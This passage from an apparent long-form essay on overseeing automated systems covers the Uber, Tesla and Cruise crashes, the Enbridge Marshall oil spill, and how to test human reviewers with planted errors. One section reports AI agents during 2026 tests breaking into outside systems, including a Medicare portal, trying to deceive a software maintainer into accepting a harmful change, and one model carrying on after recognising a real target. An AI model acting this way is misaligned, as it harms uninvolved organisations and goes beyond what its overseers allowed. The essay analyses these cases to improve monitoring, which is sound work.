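The customer who orders a parcel accepts the company's terms, and the employee gets training and a wage. The toddler's parents haven't agreed to anything and may not know that the robots exist. They also can't reduce the risk by reading a manual or choosing another supplier.

Displays usually show information about the task. The employee's screen shows each robot's route, battery and parcel because customers and managers ask about those. It doesn't show how many people had to step into the road to get past a robot, because nobody asks about that.

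The company also bears the cost of a needless emergency stop, while other people bear most of the harm from a collision. Suppose a needless stop costs the company €10, and hitting someone does €1 million of harm, of which the company pays a tenth. If the company counted all the harm, it would want the robot to stop whenever the chance of hitting someone was above 1 in 100,000, but if it counts only its own costs, it will wait until the chance is 1 in 10,000. A company can therefore calculate its own costs correctly and still set its robots to take ten times too much risk with other people.

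### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. In its 2019 report, the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

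| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg about 107 metres ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Classifies her by turns as an unknown object, a vehicle and a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back the brakes | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | |
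| 0.02 | | Starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her. For the next four seconds the software tracked her but failed to predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so a person walking steadily across the road registered as a series of new objects. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

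Uber's software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to look out for them. Its test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing this way.

Uber had programmed the one-second delay in braking because it worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If the danger remained after the delay and the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash, the car would only slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The operator got no alert when the delay began, even though Uber was relying on her in the emergencies that its software handled worst.

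She was watching a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB found nothing that would have blocked her view, and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. That would probably have been enough time, although some drivers in the Volvo experiments hit an obstacle they were looking at.

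### The protections Uber removed

The Volvo came with automatic braking for pedestrians, but Uber's engineers had it switch off whenever their own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With its automatic braking on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre repeated the scene with a dummy on a test track, the car also stopped in time or slowed greatly.

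After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which company's system would have priority, and both systems then ran at the same time. Uber could have resolved the conflict between them before the crash.

Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking easier, and gave both jobs to one person so that it could put more cars on the road. The operator had to look away from the road to check the route or record unusual events on the tablet. A second person could also have spotted a pedestrian, and would probably have discouraged the operator from watching television.

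Uber could have caught the phone use, because a camera in each car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually did so only after somebody had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks still led them to identify 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones. Nobody had checked this operator's recordings, although she had completed the same route 73 times, which made her likely to become complacent about the automation.

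### Dividing the blame

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It found that Uber contributed by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators ineffectively, and doing too little to counter their complacency, and it traced all three failings to a poor safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs found in her blood may have influenced, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

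Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, put more weight on the company's role. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that he called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to the agency's ranking of the causes. He thinks that anyone would have lost vigilance after so many uneventful laps, and that the term "automation complacency" attributes the fault to the operator's state of mind.

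The legal outcomes followed a similar ranking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

This looks like a moral crumple zone, since a person at the bottom of the organisation took the punishment. But she had more control than most of the operators in Elish's examples, because she could see the road and reach the brake. She also broke a clear rule. Boredom may explain why her attention drifted, but it doesn't fully explain why she started a television show.

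An attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg, and so would Volvo's brakes or software that kept a record of where she had been a second earlier. Calling one failure the cause and the rest contributing factors may help to decide who deserves punishment, but it is less useful for preventing the next death. Replacing this operator would have made one car safer, while Uber's decisions affected all 254 of its operators in Tempe and everyone who crossed the road in front of their cars.

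Bystanders can't inspect a company's safety plan, so a regulator has to do it for them. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Arizona's committee on self-driving vehicles had met only twice, and neither it nor the state's transport and public safety departments had collected safety information from the companies. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to apply for permission to test and to include in the application a plan for dealing with inattentive operators.

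### When the driver is also the customer

Uber's operator was an employee whom the company could train, film and dismiss, whereas Tesla sells driver assistance to the public. Its systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steer, accelerate and brake, but the owner must watch the road and be ready to take over.

On an April night in 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot came to the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, as they stood beside the SUV.

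In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the driver alone was at fault because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla has appealed, so this division of blame may not be final.

The NTSB had warned about this kind of risk in 2017, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash elsewhere in Florida, when it asked carmakers to make their systems work only in the conditions they were designed for. In his testimony to the US Senate, *Highly Automated Vehicles*, Sumwalt (2019) reports that five manufacturers described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that such limits didn't apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is safe to use. Tesla's guidance described Autopilot as suitable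 for divided highways without cross traffic, but the software let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

Tesla's reply makes some sense for the driver, who can read the guidance and decide whether to take the risk. It doesn't help a couple standing at the end of the road. If the driver decides wrongly, the couple depend on the software to block that decision, and Tesla had chosen not to make it do so.

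### Fog and glare

The American road safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving copes with fog, dust and sun glare. It opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA has found that the system failed to detect poor visibility and gave no warning until just before impact, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In some cases the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has told the regulator that a software update would have affected about a third of the nine crashes under review.

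Tesla's FSD relies on cameras alone, according to an NHTSA statement quoted in *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. Fog and glare impair the cameras and the driver's eyes at the same time, so the driver is like a second reviewer with the same evidence as the first. Radar works in fog, so adding it would give the car information when the driver can't see well. A cheaper remedy is for the system to slow down, or hand back control early, when the cameras' view deteriorates. This works only if the software can recognise the deterioration, which NHTSA doubts.

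A separate inquiry, opened in 2025, covers 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the company's self-driving technology. AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the incidents led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

### A house at the end of the street

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas. It went through the brick wall of a house and killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in her front room. The driver told police that Full Self-Driving was on.

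NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) preliminarily finds that the driver had switched the system on but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. The agency has not yet determined the probable cause. TTNews (2026) reports that Avila's family is suing Tesla, partly on the grounds that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop.

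If the finding that the driver overrode Full Self-Driving holds, the software didn't cause the acceleration, and it would be wrong to count this death as a failure of automated driving. The finding doesn't settle whether a car should accelerate when the pedal is fully pressed and a house is straight ahead. The driver says he passed out, according to Campbell (2026) in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. If he did, nobody was overseeing the car, although the data show a human override.

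Designers usually treat the override as the safeguard, because it lets a person correct the machine. In Key Largo and Katy, the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, and nothing protected the people outside from the driver. Some cars limit acceleration when they detect an obstacle close ahead, usually at low speed. Extending this to higher speeds is risky, because a false detection could take away the power a driver needs to get out of the way of a lorry. But drivers rarely need to accelerate towards a wall, so a system can let them overrule it on braking without also letting them overrule it on acceleration.

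The Katy crash is also a reason to be careful with crash counts. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in partly redacted federal records. "Engaged" covers everything from a system that steered into someone to one that the driver had overridden. A count of crashes also can't show whether a system is safer than ordinary driving without the number of miles driven.

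### What Cruise's remote staff could see

A company can also move the overseer out of the car. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, and staff in an office could help when a car got into difficulty.

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after minor collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries.

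A law firm and an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise to investigate found that the software had misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car. One of the taxi's cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not track her. The first video the taxi sent to the remote staff lasted three seconds and showed the impact but not the dragging. Cruise received the full footage only hours later.

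Even a perfect video would probably have come too late. It takes only a few seconds to drag someone 20 feet, and in that time a remote employee would have had to watch the clip, realise that the woman was under the car and send a command to stop. People on the pavement were better placed to see her but could not stop the taxi. The staff could oversee a car only while it was stuck and waiting for help.

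Cruise recalled its software and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after more kinds of collision. A stopped car can block traffic or an ambulance, but stopping gives a person time to find out whether anyone is hurt. California had already suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in 2024.

### Safer without a supervisor?

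The injury figures for Waymo, whose taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, are an argument against concluding from these crashes that every automated car needs a better supervisor.

In 2025, Waymo researchers published a comparison of the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Per mile, the driverless cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 82% fewer that injured a cyclist or motorcyclist. By September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles, and Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had.

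Waymo's own staff did the analysis, and they had to estimate how many minor crashes human drivers never report. That could shift the percentages, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large, particularly for serious injuries, which rarely go unreported.

The figures are much weaker evidence about deaths. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, Waymo's taxis would be expected to have about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, with about a one in five chance of having none. A company would need roughly 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars do better than the average. Even then, the comparison would be imperfect, because the national average includes rural roads and motorways, where Waymo had driven very little.

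The comparison is also between Waymo's taxis and ordinary drivers, so it doesn't show what a supervisor would add to a Waymo taxi, or that Teslas would be safer if their owners stopped watching. Waymo uses lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and radar as well as cameras, operates only in areas it has mapped, and tested with people at the wheel for years before removing them. Uber's test car also had lidar and radar but still badly needed its operator.

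The figures do support Bainbridge's advice to use automatic protection where harm comes within seconds. People can still decide how fast the cars may go, in what weather they may drive, and how hard they should brake when the software's confidence is low. They have weeks to make those decisions and can ask the people who live along the route.

People also have to look for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, which injury rates miss. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, found from cameras on school buses that Waymo's taxis kept driving past buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road at those times of day. Waymo did not agree, but it recalled its software in December to fix the fault. The district had a better view of the children than Waymo's staff did, but it had no power to stop the cars.

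## Watching the surroundings: pollution and other people's computer systems

The school district in Austin found out about the taxis because its buses had cameras. Harm to a river or to a stranger's computer often happens where nobody connected with the system is looking, and it can go on for hours or months before anyone notices.

### The Marshall oil spill

Enbridge, a Canadian company, pumps crude oil across Michigan through its Line 6B pipeline. In 2010, staff in Edmonton, Alberta, controlled it using screens that showed pressures, flows and alarms. On 25 July, the pipe split open in a wetland near the town of Marshall. The NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) reconstructs what the staff saw and how they interpreted it.

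| Michigan time | What happened | How the staff explained it |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 5:58 p.m. | The pipe ruptures in the last minute of a planned shutdown, and three alarms appear | The shutdown |
| By 6:03 p.m. | A system that compares oil in with oil out gives its alarm for the largest leaks | Column separation |
| Monday, 4:04 to 5:03 a.m. | First restart. Pressure at Marshall stays close to zero, and leak alarms return | Column separation |
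| 7:20 to 7:52 a.m. | Second restart, with the same result | Column separation |
| 10:16 a.m. | A shift lead asks whether to send someone to walk along the line | A regional manager suspects the computer or the instruments, and accepts a third restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas utility worker phones to report oil in a creek | |

Column separation means that a bubble of vapour has formed in the pipe. Until enough oil arrives to fill the bubble, the pressure beyond it is low and more oil enters the pipe than leaves it. A rupture produces similar readings. The remedy for column separation is to keep pumping, which is the worst response to a rupture.

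Staff began closing valves around the rupture within a minute of the phone call, more than 17 hours after the pipe broke. The NTSB estimated that the pipe had released about 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres), 81% of it pumped into the line during the two restarts, which together lasted an hour and a half. The true volume may be higher, since Michigan Public (2012) reported an official estimate that crews had already removed more than a million gallons from the creek and the Kalamazoo River. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms, and the cleanup had cost more than $767 million by the time the NTSB finished its work.

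Cracks and corrosion broke the pipe, and Enbridge had left six crack-like defects in that segment unrepaired after an inspection in 2005. But better oversight in the control room could have kept the spill much smaller.

### How the staff explained the alarms

At first, column separation was a reasonable explanation. Few of the staff had ever dealt with a rupture, while column separation was common when a line started or stopped. But it usually occurs where the ground rises and falls, and the ground around Marshall is fairly flat. Leak alarms on Line 6B were also rare. The staff could have looked up both facts, but the NTSB found that the operators accepted the explanation without doing so.

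The night shift was trying to get oil moving again, so they took low pressure to mean that the line needed more oil. After nearly an hour of pumping, oil was going in at about 396,000 gallons an hour, and the terminal at the far end had received about 71,000 gallons in total. If that rate had held since the restart, roughly four-fifths of the oil was missing. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". The analyst who interpreted the leak alarms thought the missing oil was filling the bubble in the line, which meant that a larger shortfall implied a larger bubble.

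The theory made one testable prediction. A shift lead had estimated that refilling the line would take about 20 minutes, and after almost an hour the pressure still hadn't recovered. The staff could have treated this as evidence of a leak, but they decided that the column separation was severe and tried again. The analyst also told them that the leak alarm was false, because the software was unreliable during column separation. This reasoning was circular, since it assumed column separation in order to dismiss some of the best evidence that the problem was something else.

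To prevent this, Enbridge required operators to shut down a line if they could not resolve column separation within 10 minutes. The night shift used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time, and one operator told investigators that staff had become used to exceeding the limit. The rule also did little to prevent restarts after a shutdown, because Enbridge's procedures did not always require operators to rule out a leak first.

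The operators also had the authority to stop the flow without fear of punishment, but they deferred to the analyst, whose job was only to judge whether an alarm was valid. After the second restart, the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong." His replacement looked back through the data, saw the sudden drop in pressure from the evening before, and told a shift lead, which led to the request to send someone out.

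Such a check would have been worth making even if a rupture seemed very unlikely. If sending a worker to walk the pipeline cost $5,000 and an early check could have saved only a tenth of the cleanup costs, Enbridge should have sent someone whenever the chance of a rupture was above about 1 in 15,000.

Enbridge's chief executive, Patrick Daniel, called the investigation fair. "You can have a safety culture and still have an accident," he said, according to InsideClimate News' *Federal Agency Blames ‘Complete Breakdown of Safety at Enbridge’* (2012). That may be true of a pipe that breaks without warning, but it is a weaker defence of the 17 hours that followed, when staff twice broke a safety rule they were used to breaking.

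### When nobody calls

The regional manager turned down the check. "We haven't had any phone calls," he said, and he thought people near a rupture would notice the smell.

A resident called 911 at 9:25 on Sunday evening to report a very strong smell of gas or crude oil. Firefighters searched for a gas leak with a meter that would probably not detect crude oil unless the oil was very close, and left when they found nothing. Seven more people called 911 in the 14 hours after the first call, and dispatchers told them that the fire department had already been out. Nobody in the emergency services called Enbridge. Like the control room, the firefighters had interpreted an ambiguous sign in terms of the job they had come to do.

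Silence is strong evidence of safety only if a leak would probably have led to a call. Let *q* be the chance that somebody would have told the control room by now if there were a leak. Hearing nothing multiplies the odds of a leak by 1 − *q*. If *q* is 90%, silence cuts the odds to a tenth, but if *q* is 20%, they fall by only a fifth. Enbridge had reason to think *q* was low. In a 2009 survey, only 47% of the emergency officials who replied felt very well informed about pipelines in their community, and the brochures Enbridge mailed didn't show where its pipeline ran.

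The control room could have asked Enbridge's maintenance shop in Marshall for information. Twenty-four minutes after the utility worker's call, an employee there confirmed that there was oil on the ground. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room had sought information from people in the area before then.

### Negative side effects

The people in the control room would at least have agreed that a wetland matters, but an AI system trained to maximise a score takes account of the wetland only if it affects the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the resulting damage "negative side effects". One example is a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase in its path. Suppose that going around the vase takes 12 seconds and going through it takes 10. If the designer rewards only speed, the robot scores higher by breaking the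 vase, because anything left out of the objective is treated as worthless.

The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but would then have to do the same for the laptop, the carpet and everything else in the room. Amodei, Olah and colleagues therefore discuss penalising change in general, so that the robot maximises

−(seconds taken) − *λ* × (change to the room)

where *λ* sets how many seconds a unit of change is worth. If a broken vase counts as 5 units, the robot will go around it whenever *λ* is above 0.4.

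This still leaves open what to compare the room with. If it is compared with how it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving the chairs. Comparing it with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing avoids this problem, but somebody has to predict that outcome. The measure of change may also treat a broken vase the same as a moved chair, and if *λ* is too high, the robot won't move the box at all.

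An overseer who watches only the results of the task will miss damage to the surroundings, which the robot's objective also leaves out. They will prefer a 10-second run that broke the vase to a 12-second run that didn't, because they see only the times. If developers train the robot on such ratings, they will teach it to break vases. Enbridge's staff had far more information, but their screens only showed data about the oil in the pipe, not the oil in the creek.

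### AI agents and other people's systems

An AI agent with internet access can affect anyone else online. In 2026, several organisations found that agents they were testing or training had acted against people and organisations that had no part in the work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes in its *Incident Report* what happened when it gave agents a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers similar tests of its Claude models. In Australia, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs that case from emails and text messages released to parliament.

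| | AISI's tests | Anthropic's tests | The Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | A software project's maintainer and others whom an agent tried to deceive | Three organisations | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| Who noticed | The maintainer, and separately AISI's security team | Anthropic, when it reviewed past tests | OpenAI, when it reviewed past runs |
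| How long it took | Up to three days | Up to about three months | Nearly eight weeks |
| What the overseers had not been watching | The tests as they ran | The tests as they ran, and whether the machines could reach the internet | The agent's contact with outside websites as it happened |

AISI ran its exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Nine of the 10 runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. These figures don't show how often agents behave like this in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse, some runs had faulty instructions, and some agents reused what an earlier one had left online.

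In the most serious case, an agent tried to get a harmful change accepted into a public software project, and the maintainer refused. The maintainer had no part in AISI's test, but the change needed the maintainer's approval. AISI found no resulting harm, and it stopped the tests within about an hour of its security alert. It also admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. Organisations that test agents should not count on such vigilance, because software reviewers already have more AI-written changes than they can read closely.

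Anthropic found its three incidents in 6 of 141,006 test runs. A person who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95% chance. An automatic alert whenever a test machine contacted the outside world would have been much more useful. But Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests both believed the machines had no internet access, so they had no obvious reason to watch for it.

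Anthropic had also told the models that they had no internet access. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which was correct. As in the control room, a wrong belief about the situation made ordinary evidence look like support for that belief. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but it trains the models and so has an interest in that conclusion. In one of the three incidents, an older model recognised that its target was real and carried on.

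The agent obtained non-public files from the Medicare portal on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

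OpenAI's strategy chief told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its tests in real time and gets an alert if a model uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this had enabled OpenAI to notify the New South Wales government of another intrusion within 48 hours, as Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports. Australia plans to make companies report such incidents immediately. At present, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose them, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

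A duty to report would help only after a company had noticed an incident. In the Medicare case, it could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and its email, but not the 54 days before that.

Companies can't rely on the people affected to notice a problem. Services Australia had missed the intrusion, and so had both of the organisations that Anthropic reached. A company that assumed its agents were behaving properly because nobody had complained would be repeating the regional manager's mistake. Sometimes the people affected do notice first. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI didn't notice until well after the threat was contained, according to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

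### One agent, from the outside

Suppose a consultancy has an agent that collects medicine prices from 40 public websites every night and emails the agencies that run them when figures are missing. An employee checks the finished spreadsheet at nine each morning. The questions about reach, reporting and stopping show how much that employee can't see:

| Within the agent's reach | What reports on it now | Who can stop the agent now | What the firm should change |
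|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 websites | The agent's own log | Nobody until nine | Record every connection on a separate machine, and stop work on any site that refuses a request |
| Every other website | Nothing | Nobody | Block all addresses that are not on the list |
| Officials who get its emails | Their replies, which go to the agent | Nobody | Hold each email until the employee approves it, and send replies to the employee |
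| The firm's client files | Nothing | Nobody | Remove the agent's access |

Checking the prices more carefully wouldn't reveal an intrusion, because the spreadsheet could look the same whether the agent had read a published page or copied a private file. Restricting the agent to a list of approved sites isn't enough either, since a firm that collects medical data might well have approved the Medicare portal for its published statistics. The agent therefore also needs a limit on what it may do at each site, such as reading only published pages.

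Refusals deserve particular attention. In the Medicare case, the agent turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from another agency. An agent that has to fill in a spreadsheet treats a refusal as an obstacle, but the site's owner may have meant to keep the agent out. Some refusals will be false alarms, because overloaded websites also turn requests away. If this happens at 2% of the sites each night, the employee will find about one interrupted site on most mornings. The prices can wait, so stopping does little harm.

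Before the first night, someone should try to open a forbidden address from the agent's machine, since Anthropic and its supplier were both wrong about what their machines could reach. The emails should give the name and phone number of a person who can switch the agent off, and someone has to answer that phone at night. The firm also needs a security contact at each of the 40 websites, because it may be a day or more before anyone can act on a warning sent to a general inbox.

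## Testing the oversight, and what to do if it fails

To find out whether the employee who approves the agent's emails would stop a bad one, the firm has to submit some bad emails for approval and count how many get through. Trying to open a forbidden address from the agent's machine tests only the firm's block on those addresses.

A busier workplace has more decisions to count. Suppose a hospital has an agent that turns doctors' notes into medication orders and requests the drugs from a store shared by all the wards. A pharmacist must approve each order. The agent writes 2,000 orders a week, and about 1% of them are wrong.

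### Running the test

1. Write down the harms that the pharmacists are supposed to catch, and what share of each they must catch to pass. The hospital should do this before it sees any results, because almost any score looks acceptable to people who have already bought the system.
2. Plant seeded errors of each kind. Take an order that two experienced pharmacists have separately confirmed, and change one thing, such as the dose. Somebody must stand ready to stop a planted order that gets approved.
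3. Include the surroundings. For example, plant an order that uses up the store's last doses of an antidote that another ward may need tonight.
4. Measure misses and false overrides during ordinary shifts, with the usual queue and interruptions. The pharmacists should know that the hospital plants errors, but not when.
5. Repeat the test after every change to the system, such as a new model, a redesigned screen or a heavier workload.

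Some of the pharmacists' objections to real orders will be right, so somebody has to check them to count the false overrides. Suppose the pharmacists reverse 74 real orders in a week, and the check finds that 15 of the orders were wrong. The other 59 reversals are false overrides, about 3% of the correct orders. The hospital needs both this rate and the miss rate to apply the break-even condition.

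*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgments in science, also includes making one known change to a verified answer. It compares a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. A hospital could make the same comparison with its pharmacists. If they catch far more planted errors when asked to look for them, they have the necessary knowledge and evidence, and the hospital should work on their attention or workload. If they still miss the errors, a rest break won't help.

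Published research cannot replace testing the hospital's own staff. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on oversight is either conceptual or relies on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks.

### How much 60 planted errors can show

Suppose the hospital plants 60 errors and the pharmacists catch 54, or 90%. Luck matters a good deal in such a small test. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well. If the pharmacists catch a share *p* of *n* planted errors, a standard formula (Wilson's) gives the ends of that range as

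(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*n*)

For 54 out of 60, the range is about 80% to 95%. If the hospital had set the pass mark at 85%, it couldn't tell whether the pharmacists had passed. The total can also hide a weakness:

| Kind of error | Planted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 20 | 20 | 84% to 100% |
| Dangerous combination of drugs | 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
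| Uses up drugs another ward needs | 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% |
| All | 60 | 54 | 80% to 95% |

Showing that the miss rate is very low takes far more planted errors. If pharmacists miss 1% of errors, their chance of catching *n* in a row is 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5% at 299. The hospital therefore needs about 300 planted errors, with none missed, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. If the pharmacists miss one, it needs about 470. At 60 a week, planting 300 errors takes five weeks, or fifteen if the hospital wants the same assurance for each of the three kinds of error, and the developer may replace the model before the test ends.

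Comparing results before and after a change is hard for the same reason. If the pharmacists catch 48 of 60 errors after an update, the fall from 90% to 80% could well be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, the hospital would need to plant about 200 errors before the update and 200 after it. A quick test after each change can reveal a collapse, but it will often miss a moderate decline. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, concludes that organisations can make oversight effective only by evaluating and revising it repeatedly. It recommends measuring long-term outcomes as well as the errors that overseers catch.

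### Why the score is usually too high

The pharmacists probably catch a smaller share of real errors than of planted ones. Planting raises the share of wrong orders from 1% in a normal week to nearly 4% during the test, which counteracts the prevalence effect. The benefit lasts if the hospital keeps planting errors at the same rate all year, but if it tests for only one week a year, the score applies only to that week.

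Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Whoever plants an error has to think of it first, and the most dangerous errors may be ones that nobody has thought of. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants worked with a coding agent whose programs sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The share of these defects they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A tester who planted only easy defects would have reported fairly good oversight. The hospital can reduce this problem by planting copies of real errors that got past a pharmacist and were discovered later.

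One error can also make people more alert to the next. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These groups are tiny, but the result is a reason to spread planted errors out instead of submitting them in batches.

### Planted threats at airports

Many airports already test their staff in this way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When the security officer presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the officer checks the image again with the planted item removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The European Union requires extra training for officers who score too low, and some airports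 reward or penalise staff according to their scores.

The scores do reflect how well officers find real objects. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 officers saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. An officer whose score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But officers found 79% of the smuggled items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. The scores therefore help to compare officers, but a score of 90% doesn't mean that an officer would find 90% of real threats.

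Comparing individuals takes many planted images. About 100 per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance. Reliability should be at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the officer, and that took 214 images on average. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

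*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If pharmacists differed from one another as much as these officers did, testing each pharmacist with 60 planted errors would give a reliability of only about 0.58. The hospital could use such a test to judge its pharmacists as a group, but not to decide which of them needs retraining.

*Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined whether officers find planted threats because they look artificial. Eighty-three officers viewed X-ray images from a real airport. In about one planted image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. But the study estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The choice of bag mattered much more. Without the images of uncluttered baggage,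 the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower, and a terrorist would probably choose a cluttered bag. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) had already recommended a large collection of planted items that represents the real threats.

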